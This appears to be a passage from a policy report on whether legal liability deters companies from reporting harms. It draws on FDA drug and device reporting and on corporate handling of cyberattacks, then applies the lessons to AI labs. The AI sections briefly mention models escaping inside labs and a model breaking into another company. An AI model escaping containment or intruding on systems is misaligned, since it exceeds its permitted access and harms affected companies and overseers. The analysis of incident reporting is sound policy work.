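The malfunction rule covers faults that hurt nobody but would probably cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. Device makers, unlike AI labs, therefore have to report some near misses. Hospitals also have device-reporting duties, but manufacturers file more than 95 percent of the reports in MAUDE, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

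Anyone, including lawyers looking for clients, can search MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device adverse event reports. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) quotes an industry account of plaintiffs' lawyers who "scour FDA databases" for possible cases.

### What the law protects

According to Law Journal Newsletters (2013), the FDA recognized that companies would hesitate to disclose adverse events for fear of prosecution or liability, so it wrote a no-admission clause into the drug rule. Under the clause, a report does not necessarily mean that the company thinks its drug caused the harm, and the company "need not admit, and may deny" that the report is an admission. FindLaw's *When I submit a report, does the information in my report constitute* reproduces a similar clause for devices. Congress also put a no-admission clause into the statute, and that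 clause extends to food, dietary supplements and cosmetics (OpenJurist, *21 USC 379v*).

If the patient with liver damage sues, the clause only stops the patient's lawyers from treating the report as an admission that the pill was to blame. They may still be able to use it as proof of notice, which means showing that the company had heard of liver damage by a certain date. MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation* explains that some courts have admitted device reports for this purpose despite the disclaimers. Tippett and Chen cite a legal guide that describes the same use of reports about an over-the-counter painkiller.

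Doctors and hospitals get stronger protection than manufacturers. The FDA can't publicly release the names of patients, health professionals or hospitals in drug reports. Another FDA rule generally bars manufacturers from revealing who volunteered a report, and overrides state laws that would require them to. Congress went further for devices by barring the use of reports from hospitals, their staff or doctors as evidence in civil suits between private parties, unless whoever filed the report knew it was false. Manufacturers' reports don't have that protection. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act also makes hospitals' internal work on medical errors privileged, and pilots who report near misses have a comparable arrangement.

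Companies report drug and device harms mostly because the law requires it. If a drug maker doesn't file reports or keep records, the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

### Why doctors don't report

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for side effects and calculated the share that had never been reported to the official system. The median share was 94 percent. Doctors in general practice left 80 percent of serious reactions unreported, compared with 95 percent of all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95 percent.

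Fear of lawsuits explains only a small part of why health professionals underreport adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 studies of the reasons.

| Reason | Share of studies that found it |
|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report or how, or thinking that only serious reactions count | 86% |
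| Lack of time, interest or motivation | 85% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are already known to be safe | 46% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% |
| Doubt that anyone can tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% |
| Fear of involvement in a lawsuit | 29% |

Even in the studies that found a fear of lawsuits, only about a fifth of respondents on average gave it as a reason for not reporting. The figures may understate the fear, because doctors may find it easier to admit in a survey to being busy than to being afraid. Fewer than a tenth of the studies came from the Americas, so the review is also limited evidence about doctors who work under US malpractice law. But effort and doubt come up so much more often that legal fear is unlikely to be the main reason. Training courses raised reporting only temporarily.

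Doctors also have less to fear from reporting than manufacturers do, because they didn't make the product and their names are confidential by law. The evidence on doctors therefore can't settle whether fear of legal consequences affects what companies report.

### How late companies are

In 2015 Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected drug events that companies had sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014. Companies missed the 15-day deadline for 160,383 of them, or 9.9 percent, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. Nearly a quarter of those late reports arrived more than 180 days after the company got the information, according to the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills.

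Companies were slower to report when the patient had died. They filed 88.3 percent of death reports on time, compared with 90.7 percent of other reports, so a death report was about a quarter more likely to be late. MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* reports that the link held after the researchers accounted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions, who had told the manufacturer, and whether the report was on paper.

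Deaths are the events most likely to lead to expensive lawsuits, so one would expect this pattern if legal caution slowed reporting. One would also expect it if companies took longer to check the facts of a death. Ma and colleagues raised this second possibility, though they noted that the rule gives companies no extra time for checking. They thought they had probably underestimated the problem, since FDA warning letters accuse some manufacturers of classifying serious events as minor, which would remove the 15-day deadline.

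A study published in *The BMJ* in March 2025 compared the date on which device manufacturers said they had learned of an event with the date on which the FDA received the report, for 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* puts the number that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million, but more than half of those had missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 reports, or 13.5 percent, were definitely late, and two-thirds of these reached the FDA more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

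The journal's figures allow a comparison by type of event:

| Type of event | All reports | Definitely late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 13% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14% |

Device makers filed late reports half as often for deaths as for malfunctions, the opposite of what fear of lawsuits would predict. The comparison is rough because manufacturers may have left out dates more often for some types of event, and because companies often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive.

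Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that some of the problems were specific to certain companies. The device maker BD, which had among the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after a March 2020 inspection, and that it had not been holding back customers' complaints. If so, BD filed many of its late reports while catching up on old records. But Philips, which recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because of crumbling foam, had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before it notified the FDA, according to an investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica.

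Neither study could establish motives. A defense lawyer would gain little from filing late, since the complaint would still be in the company's files and the delay would look bad to a jury. Managers might gain more, because sales would continue as normal until a new warning was issued. Weak enforcement meant that delay carried little regulatory risk for either. Rita Redberg, the editor of the journal that published the 2015 study, noted that the FDA had taken no disciplinary action over missed deadlines.

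### What GlaxoSmithKline left out of its Avandia reports

Studies of late reports can't count the reports that companies never file. Those usually come to light through an investigation, as they did with Avandia, a diabetes pill that the FDA approved in 1999. By 2006, its British maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), was selling roughly $3 billion of it a year.

An earlier legal dispute helped prompt the first public alarm about GSK's diabetes drug Avandia. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK over unpublished trials of its antidepressant Paxil, and the company agreed to post its trial results online. The cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski drew on those results for a combined analysis of 42 Avandia trials, and in May 2007 they reported that patients taking the drug had 43 percent higher odds of a heart attack. GSK had already sent the FDA its own combined analysis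 in 2006, which also pointed to a higher risk of heart problems.

In July 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge of failing to report safety data on Avandia to the FDA. According to the Justice Department, the company omitted data from its required reports between 2001 and 2007. The missing data included information on certain studies done after the drug went on sale, and on two studies that GSK did because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart.

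GSK paid a criminal fine of $242.6 million for this, less than a tenth of the drug's sales in a good year. The fine was part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered the illegal marketing of Paxil and another antidepressant, Wellbutrin.

The plea proves that a company withheld safety data from its regulator despite a clear legal duty to report it, but not why. The best-known evidence of motive points to sales. In July 2010 The New York Times published a 2001 email in which an executive wrote, about a trial comparing Avandia with its main rival, that nobody outside the company should see the data. Most patients' lawsuits over heart attacks came after the 2007 paper, so they can't explain omissions that began six years earlier, though a careful lawyer could have foreseen the lawsuits.

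A GSK lawyer went on trial in a related case about Wellbutrin. In 2002 the FDA had asked the company, without a subpoena, whether it was promoting the drug for unapproved uses such as weight loss. Lauren Stevens, an in-house lawyer, led the response, denied this, and did not hand over slides that some of the company's paid speakers had used. Prosecutors charged Stevens with obstruction and making false statements. In May 2011 the judge acquitted Stevens before the case reached the jury, finding that the lawyer had relied in good faith on advice from outside counsel. The case shows how much a lawyer can leave out of a voluntary response to a regulator without committing a crime, at least when other lawyers have approved it.

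After 2007, it also became less clear whether Avandia raised the risk of heart attack. The FDA severely restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a new review of a large trial found no higher risk than with standard diabetes drugs. GSK's offense was withholding evidence that the agency needed to judge the risk, which would have been an offense even if the drug had been safe.

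*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, a study of 15 drugs and one device, judges that the makers of about ten products, including Avandia, hid evidence of harm from the FDA or its advisers. The study covers only products with very serious side effects, so it can't show how common such concealment is. It also credits plaintiffs' lawyers with finding, in 2010, a 1993 company report of scarring in mice that had received gadodiamide, a dye for medical scans.

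### Twenty years of unpublished device reports

From 1999 to 2019, manufacturers filed millions of device reports with the FDA, which didn't publish them.

According to Galasso and Luo, by the 1990s the FDA was receiving thousands of device reports a month and had about 15 people to review them. It began letting makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead of a separate report for each event, under a program called alternative summary reporting. The program started with 12 types of device and grew to 102. The FDA ended it in June 2019, three months after Kaiser Health News revealed it. By then the program had received 5.8 million reports, compared with 8.2 million in the public database over the same period. The FDA said the summaries didn't fit the public database's format. A former FDA commissioner told reporters he had never heard of the program.

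The program allowed Galasso and Luo to compare reports that lawyers could see with reports they couldn't. They followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and recorded which products were the subject of large federal lawsuits. The more reports a product had in the public database, the more likely it was to face litigation. Additional reports in the unpublished program had no such effect. The result held when they left out the original 12 types of device, whose problems lawyers might already have known about.

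This is useful evidence on premise 2 of the chilling-effect claim, that telling a government adds to a company's legal exposure. Here the added exposure came from publication. On these figures, a company that told only the FDA was no more likely to be sued than if it had filed nothing, though it would still have had to hand over its records if someone sued for another reason.

The finding calls for some caution. The program excluded deaths and some serious injuries, so the unpublished reports were less alarming on average than the published ones. Lawsuits were also rare and affected only 28 of 2,089 device types. There is little sign that companies used the program to avoid the attention of lawyers. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that it simply saved work, and many companies didn't know it existed.

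Publication also reduced innovation, according to *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (2025). Cunningham and Kao compared types of device affected by the FDA's 2019 release of the unpublished reports with types that weren't, and found that innovation fell by 19 percent in the affected markets. They also found that most of this decline did not come from companies losing the ability to keep their own bad news private.

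Neither paper measures whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies report less, but a Supreme Court decision offers a way to find out. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, and Galasso and Luo found that litigation over those devices then fell. If fear of lawsuits discourages reporting, the makers of those devices should have started to report more, or faster, than other device makers. Galasso and Luo used the ruling to study new products, not reporting. The *BMJ* figures hint that the makers with the most legal protection were no quicker to report. High-risk devices, which usually need the strictest review, had the worst record, with 22.4 percent of reports with usable dates filed late, against 6.9 percent for low-risk devices. However, high-risk devices differ from low-risk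 ones in many other ways.

After *Riegel*, patients could no longer easily claim that a device was badly designed, so some argued instead that the manufacturer had injured them by failing to report earlier problems to the FDA. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim by a man left paralyzed by a Medtronic pain pump. Arizona's Supreme Court rejected the theory in 2018, holding that state law imposes no duty to report to the FDA, and courts elsewhere disagree. Where courts accept the theory, liability gives companies a reason to report.

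Lawsuits may also slow product improvements. Galasso and Luo found that a company's applications to sell new devices in a product category fell by about 40 percent while it was fighting a major lawsuit in that category, and recovered after the case ended. One likely reason is that plaintiffs may present a redesign as proof that the old version was defective. Devices introduced during or after litigation were safer than earlier ones, so the lawsuits seem to have delayed improvements without preventing them.

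### When lawsuits produce reports

Lawsuits can also inflate the number of harm reports. The makers of isotretinoin, an acne drug best known as Accutane, faced many claims that it caused inflammatory bowel disease. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (Stobaugh et al., 2013) examined 3.3 million cases in the FDA's drug database from 2003 to 2011. Lawyers had filed almost 90 percent of the reports linking the drug to the disease, but only 3.6 percent of reports overall, according to MedEsthetics. A later study of patients' medical records, *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Gupta, Ray et al., 2025), found no increased risk. The number of reports alone would have strongly suggested a risk that probably didn't exist.

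Two FDA officials wrote in a letter that reports connected with lawsuits can affect the agency's ability to detect genuine risks (Brennan 2019, *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*). Part of the increase in these reports follows from the reporting rules, which require manufacturers to consider information from any source, including lawsuits against them. Guidehouse's *Plaintiff Claims in Pharma and Device Product Liability Cases* notes that sorting frivolous claims from real ones takes a lot of time, and that the FDA has shown companies little sympathy.

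Drug makers often argue in court that lawyers' television advertisements inflate the number of reports. Tippett and Chen tested this with 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs that the advertisements had targeted over one year. They compared weekly and monthly report counts with the amount of advertising and found no significant relationship, but reports rose with FDA safety actions, news coverage and Google searches. Lawyers who represent thousands of clients can still file a report for each one, as they seem to have done with isotretinoin, but a viewer who sees an advertisement is more likely to call the law firm than to contact the FDA.

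Supporters of product liability argue that it uncovers hidden dangers and deters companies from withholding information from the FDA. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* found no empirical evidence that such effects are widespread. Litigation over Avandia and gadodiamide brought out information that regulators lacked, but a few examples can't establish how often this happens.

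### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

AI labs and drug companies both have to decide what to do with weak early evidence. One patient with liver damage is almost no evidence that a pill is harmful, but thirty similar reports from different hospitals may be strong evidence, and only the FDA is likely to see all thirty. Likewise, one lab might dismiss a model's escape as a quirk of its test setup, but an agency that knew of similar escapes at three labs would not.

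Drug companies must report serious harm without first deciding whether their product caused it, since nobody can be sure of the cause at that stage. AI rules often leave more to the company's judgment, as California's deception clause does. Drug companies have similar discretion only over harm in their own studies of drugs on sale, which are the studies that AI labs' safety tests most resemble. GSK's omissions also included data from its own studies. If the comparison holds, AI labs can most easily withhold findings from their own tests.

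AI labs, like drug and device makers, fear that a report will count as an admission. The FDA's experience suggests that a no-admission clause would only partly reassure them, because a report can still be used to prove that a company knew about a problem. Confidentiality seems to matter more than such a clause for the risk of being sued, at least for devices. California has already exempted labs' incident reports from its public records law, so a report there is closer to the FDA's unpublished summaries than to an entry in MAUDE, the agency's public database of device reports.

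Drug companies, however, have a clearer duty than AI labs. A hospital stay is easy to recognize, and a company can check whether an event is unexpected by reading its own label. There is no comparable list of the ways an AI model might misbehave. OpenAI blamed its silence about the wiki posts on the lack of a standard. That explanation resembles doctors' doubts more than GSK's concealment, and definitions as clear as those in the drug rule would help.

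Drug and device companies have also had decades to build reporting departments, and the law requires drug makers to have written procedures for handling complaints. AI labs have had binding duties only since August 2025. Even with their experience, drug companies missed the deadline for about one urgent report in ten. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found 943 reports in the MAUDE database on devices that use AI, many with important fields left blank, although the manufacturers were working within an established system. New rules for labs are therefore unlikely to produce complete or punctual reporting at first.

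Doctors, patients and pharmacists can also report harms to the FDA, even if the drug maker doesn't. Few of them do, but the company can't count on their silence. By contrast, when an AI model escapes inside a lab and harms nobody, the only witnesses work for the lab or its evaluators.

The FDA can act on what it learns. It employs doctors and statisticians who can interpret a report, and it can change a drug's label or take the drug off the market. That power gives companies a strong reason not to anger the agency, but also a reason to fear what it will do with bad news. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive an AI lab's report, but it has no power to withdraw a model. A lab therefore risks less by reporting than a drug company does, but it has less reason to think that its report will prevent harm.

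## Why companies under-report cyberattacks

When researchers asked lawyers who run investigations of cyberattacks, many said they tell the investigators not to write a final report. This is the strongest evidence for premise 3 of the chilling-effect claim, that lawyers advise companies to record and share less. Research on drug and device makers shows when companies reported harms late, but not whether lawyers contributed to the delay.

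Share prices also suggest that companies keep some of their worst attacks secret, but don't show why. Disclosure laws have led to more reports, but these usually contain little detail. There is also little evidence that prosecuting concealment has changed lawyers' advice about what to put in writing.

### How lawyers came to run the investigations

A company that finds hackers in its network usually hires a forensic firm to work out how the attackers got in, what they took and how to keep them out. The company's lawyers often direct that work. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied what difference this makes by conducting 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022, speaking to 23 lawyers as well as forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They took notes instead of recording because early conversations suggested that recording would make people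 uncomfortable or drive them away, and later sent everyone a summary to check.

Interviews like these can show how a practice works but not how common it is. The researchers also left out in-house counsel, who rarely specialize in breaches, so the advice they describe comes from outside law firms.

Insurers did much to put lawyers in charge of the response to cyberattacks. The first breaches that US companies had to announce involved customers' personal data, and lawsuits were among the largest costs, so insurers brought in lawyers early to limit those costs. They kept doing this for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, although these lead to fewer lawsuits. One forensic investigator said that many of the emergency numbers on cyber insurance policies ring at a law firm. Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018, and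 outside counsel directed 49 percent of the investigations by the security company CrowdStrike in 2020.

Much of this work goes to a few specialized law firms that insurers have approved in advance. Some, known as "breach mills", handle thousands of cases a year at low hourly rates by following the same procedure each time. Forensic firms depend on the law firms for business, and one investigator admitted to being much more afraid of the lawyers than of the client.

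Lawyers justify their role mainly by privilege, which may cover the forensic firm's findings if a lawyer hired the firm.

### Why courts ordered companies to hand over their reports

In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they signed an agreement with Mandiant, a forensic company, to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers first. Customers sued and demanded a copy, and in June 2020 a federal judge in the Eastern District of Virginia ruled that they were entitled to it (*In re Capital One*).

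The bank had to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. It couldn't, because it already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services, and the new agreement mainly added the lawyers. It had also paid Mandiant from its cybersecurity budget and only later relabeled the payments as legal expenses.

The report had gone to the bank's board, its financial regulators, its outside auditor and dozens of employees. The judge saw no error in treating this as evidence that the report served business purposes. Sharing the report with regulators therefore not only risked waiving protection but also helped show that the report had never qualified for it. Capital One didn't appeal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*.

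In the next case, hackers attacked the law firm Clark Hill in September 2017. A former client, Guo Wengui, sued after his confidential information became public. Clark Hill claimed to have used the arrangement that had worked for Target, with one investigation by its usual security contractor for business reasons and another by the consultants Duff & Phelps for its lawyers.

Judge Boasberg (2021), in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, found no evidence that the usual contractor had investigated the cause of the attack. The contractor's work seemed to stop just as Duff & Phelps arrived. Clark Hill had also refused to answer Guo's written questions about the attack, saying that everything it understood about it came from its lawyers and their consultants. That answer was meant to keep the facts privileged, but it undermined Clark Hill's claim that there had been a separate business investigation.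 The Duff & Phelps report contained pages of security recommendations, and Clark Hill had shared it with its own technical staff and the FBI. Boasberg ordered Clark Hill to hand over the report and answer the questions, without deciding whether giving the report to the FBI had waived privilege.

The third company was Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores. It hired a law firm on May 29, 2019, the day it learned of a possible breach, and the firm brought in the forensic company Kroll the next day (McGuireWoods, 2021). According to Hunton's *Another Court Deems Forensic Investigation Report Neither Privileged Nor Work Product Protected*, the stated purpose of Kroll's contract was to find out whether an intrusion had compromised sensitive data. The court reasoned that a company that doesn't yet know whether it has suffered a breach isn't preparing for a lawsuit over one.

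McGuireWoods noted that only a handful of companies had managed to protect their investigations. One was the credit-reporting company Experian, whose lawyers protected the forensic report partly by giving the company's own incident response team only a redacted version.

The law may be moving in companies' favor. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) sees a 2025 appeals court ruling about the electricity company FirstEnergy as a possible turning point. The case concerned bribery, and the court held that privilege depends on whether a company sought legal advice, not on how it later used that advice. Debevoise, which represented Capital One, wrote in *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) that there is "still a path" to protecting forensic reports.

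### Investigations without a written report

Capital One's lawyers had followed standard practice, so their defeat alarmed other lawyers. Some responded by separating the investigation further from the company's ordinary business. They hired forensic firms that had never worked for the client, paid them through the law firm or the client's legal budget, and let fewer employees see the results. Some employees who knew the network best had to leave calls as soon as they had given the lawyers the information they wanted. Investigators complained that a new firm has to learn the network while the attack may still be under way.

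Other lawyers decided it was safest to have no written report. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One lawyer estimated that there was a written report in 75 percent of cases before the Capital One ruling and in fewer than 25 percent after it. A forensic investigator said that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

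Lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the company had good security and had responded well. One said the findings are sometimes too bad to put in writing. As a result, the companies that could learn the most from an attack are less likely to have a written record of it.

Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One described a forensic firm that proposes nine improvements to a client that makes only three. If another attack succeeds because the client skipped one of the other six, the list will help the plaintiffs. This is the 6D effect, except that the lawyer removes the warning before the client has to act on it. Law firms give similar advice in public. A LexBlog post about the Clark Hill ruling tells companies to avoid recommendations in a report meant for lawyers and to focus on "assisting counsel, not improving data security". Hinshaw's *No Protection for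 Vendor's Forensic Report in Post-Breach Litigation?* suggests considering whether the forensic firm should write a report at all.

Many lawyers thought it was enough to give the client recommendations orally, but forensic investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 network addresses that a client needs to block, and that the person who hears the advice may soon leave the company. Another said technical managers use written reports to persuade executives to pay for better security, and can't do so if only the lawyers receive the findings. A few lawyers agreed that oral briefings weren't enough.

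Legal risk doesn't fully explain the advice. Most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, and few of the lawsuits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that specialized law firms may exaggerate the danger because privilege makes them indispensable. If so, a company can receive very cautious advice even when its legal risk is low.

### What officials receive

Lawyers share different information depending on who is asking. The table summarizes what interviewees told Schwarcz and colleagues, though some entries come from only one or two people.

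| Recipient | What lawyers usually share |
|---|---|
| Insurers | Facts by phone, almost never a written report |
| FBI | Oral updates |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | One lawyer always complies with its requests, to protect the client's relationship with it |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Many lawyers think cooperation isn't worthwhile |
| State insurance regulator | Usually what it asks for, since it can revoke an insurer's license |
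| Payment-card companies | A full report by an approved investigator, because their contracts require it |

The FTC did badly at getting companies to share information because lawyers saw no reward for cooperating with it. Many believed the agency either lacked the staff to bring a case or would punish a company however helpful it had been. The SEC and state insurance regulators can also punish companies, but companies deal with them regularly and expect to need their goodwill. The threat of penalties alone therefore doesn't predict how much companies tell officials.

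Lawyers also worried about information passing between agencies. One noted that the FTC often asks for anything a company has given to another part of government, which made it risky to speak freely to the FBI. A regulator said this fear made it harder for agencies to collect information. Another regulator had almost stopped asking for reports, because usually nobody was writing them.

Congress has provided that certain cyber reports to the government don't waive privilege, but such a rule doesn't help when nobody has written an analysis to share. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting a company's response to a breach from discovery regardless of who leads it, while requiring the company to disclose specified technical evidence separately.

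### Attacks that companies keep secret

In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Companies lost about 3.6 percent of their market value in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, but only about 0.7 percent after a disclosed one. The researchers concluded that managers tend to reveal minor attacks and hide serious ones.

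They estimated that managers disclose when investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance of an attack. The share price then already reflects some of the bad news, so an announcement lowers it less. Similarly, in the invented calculation earlier, disclosure became more attractive as a secret became more likely to surface.

The price falls may overstate how much worse the withheld attacks were, because investors may punish a company for concealment as well as for the attack. The study also can't include attacks that nobody discovered.

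In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in cases where companies withheld attacks, which is evidence of a motive unrelated to lawsuits. Managers were less likely to trade on the information before disclosure if state law clearly required a report, and more likely to if the decision was left to their judgment. Clear reporting duties seem to restrain managers who would profit from delay, although the finding concerns trading and not the number of unreported attacks.

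In a 2023 survey by Bitdefender, 42 percent of IT and security staff said that someone had told them to keep a breach confidential when they knew it should be reported, and 30 percent said they had done so. Bitdefender sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming figures, and the survey doesn't show whether the instructions came from lawyers.

### State notification laws

In 2003, California became the first state to require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. By 2018 every state had a similar law. Because states adopted these laws at different times, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare identity theft in states with and without them. Using complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, they estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent.

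The effect is modest, but notification comes after the original theft. It can only help people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and push companies toward better security. The estimate also measures harm to consumers, not how many companies comply.

Notification laws typically require few details about how the attackers got in or what the company did afterward, so a company can comply fully without disclosing the cause. Many attacks, including some ransomware attacks, expose no personal data and may not require notice.

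### The SEC's four-day rule

The SEC adopted a broader rule in 2023 for publicly traded companies. They must report an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, rather than of discovering it, but they must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rule took effect that December and also requires companies to describe their cybersecurity management each year, according to RANE, a risk-analysis firm.

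Companies responded by reporting more attacks without saying much about them. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed roughly the first year of filings and found a 60 percent increase in disclosed incidents, but fewer than a tenth of the disclosures described a material impact. Some companies used the section of the form reserved for material incidents to report attacks they considered immaterial or hadn't yet assessed. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to use a different section for these. A cautious lawyer has reason to favor both early filing and vague wording, because the first protects a company from the charge of missing a deadline and the second gives plaintiffs little to quote.

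Companies can be fined for describing a cyberattack too vaguely. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies over misleading accounts of intrusions. One of them, Unisys, agreed to pay $4 million. According to the SEC, the company had described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already broken in.

In May 2025, five banking groups asked the SEC to repeal the four-day disclosure requirement. According to a summary on LexBlog, they argued that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reports meant to protect critical infrastructure, that the provision for delaying disclosure is too narrow and complicated, and that companies struggle to tell mandatory from voluntary disclosures. In November 2023, before the requirement took effect, a ransomware gang tried to use it against one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, by complaining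 to the SEC that the company had failed to report the gang's attack.

In 2026, Reuters still listed the rule as binding in its account of AI companies' disclosure duties. RANE suggests that weaker enforcement would ease the burden on public companies but might lead some to spend less on security.

### Uber and SolarWinds

In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had taken data on what turned out to be about 57 million riders and drivers. The FTC was already investigating the company over an earlier breach, and its security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the agency ten days before. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a program that rewards researchers for reporting security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber publicly disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive.

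A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025. Legal advice contributed to Uber's failure to disclose the attack. An in-house lawyer on Sullivan's team, who had immunity from prosecution, testified to advising that Uber didn't need to disclose it if the hackers deleted the data and hadn't passed it on. Sullivan was also a lawyer, a former federal prosecutor and one of Uber's deputy general counsels.

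In December 2020 it came to light that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a software company. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the update. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. The agency quoted internal documents, including a presentation in which Brown had warned that the company's critical assets were "in a very vulnerable state".

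Security executives and business groups objected that the SEC's case against SolarWinds would punish employees for writing candidly about weaknesses. They argued that staff would stop giving frank presentations if these could become evidence of fraud. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims, including those about SolarWinds' statements after the attack, but let the SEC pursue a claim that the security statement on the company's website was false. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

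As critics said, internal candor helped the SEC build its case. But the surviving claim required a false public statement, so Brown's internal warning alone could not have supported it. A company can avoid that kind of case by promising less in public or by making its internal documents less frank. Only the second deprives managers of information, but a lawyer who sees an alarming presentation after the company has published its promises may find it easier to change the presentation than the promises.

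Nobody has measured whether either case changed lawyers' advice. Schwarcz and colleagues finished their interviews before the Sullivan verdict. Law firms' later guidance suggests the advice on documents has changed little. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, republished in January 2026, still warns that documents that reach regulators or plaintiffs can make it harder to resolve cases on favorable terms. This is unsurprising, because Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach from an agency that was already investigating his company. A lawyer who asks for an oral report instead of a written one isn't doing that. The conviction gives companies a strong reason not to deceive investigators, but a weaker one to volunteer findings to officials who haven't asked.

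### Which findings apply to AI labs

AI labs face the same discovery and privilege rules as Capital One and can hire the same law firms. When a lab's model breaks into another company, the incident is a cyberattack, so lawyers are likely to follow their usual procedure. A lab can depart from that procedure, as OpenAI did in its candid August account of the Hugging Face break-in.

The closest equivalent in cybersecurity to routine safety testing is the work that companies do before any breach, such as hiring people to attack their own systems. Courts seldom treat that work as privileged, yet most interviewees thought that legal risk rarely stopped companies from doing it, because the benefits were so large. However, some lawyers removed dramatic language from assessments, and one told a forensic team to leave a damning assessment permanently in draft. On this evidence, AI labs will probably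 keep testing their models, but some of their written conclusions may be milder than the results justify.

The cybersecurity findings may overstate the problem for AI, mainly because cyber insurers chose many of the lawyers who discourage written reports, and the leading AI labs have no comparable system. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most insurance coverage for AI agents' mistakes comes from policies that were written for other risks and don't price in those mistakes. They want insurers to approve technical specialists in advance, and to encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. Cyber insurers could have demanded such reports too, but they feared losing customers and weakening legal privilege in lawsuits they would have to pay for. AI insurers would have the same reasons not to demand them.

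AI labs also have much more technical expertise than the typical victim of a breach. A retailer can leave the investigation to outsiders and never read a full account, but a lab that wants to train a better model needs its own engineers to understand why the last one misbehaved. This makes it harder for lawyers to stop them from writing down their analysis.

Secrecy may be easier for AI labs than for companies hit by cyberattacks. Hackers can publish stolen data or boast about an attack, and customers may notice fraud on their accounts. Outsiders would have little reason to suspect a contained escape inside a lab, so managers would be less likely to disclose it.

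Reporting rules for AI could also repeat the weaknesses of the SEC's rules on cyberattacks. California's deception clause relies on the lab's own judgment, much as the SEC lets a company decide whether an attack is material. The SEC's experience suggests that such a rule will produce more reports, but that many will contain little detail and some companies will be late to decide whether they must report. Payment-card companies avoid this by specifying who must investigate and what the report must cover, which leaves the victim's lawyers much less to decide.

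## Which legal protections encourage reporting

Payment-card companies get reports through contracts, but lawmakers often try to make reporting less risky, whether or not they also require it. Premise 5 of the chilling-effect claim is that legal protection would lead to more reports. Five US schemes in aviation, medicine, cybersecurity and environmental law offer a partial test of this premise.

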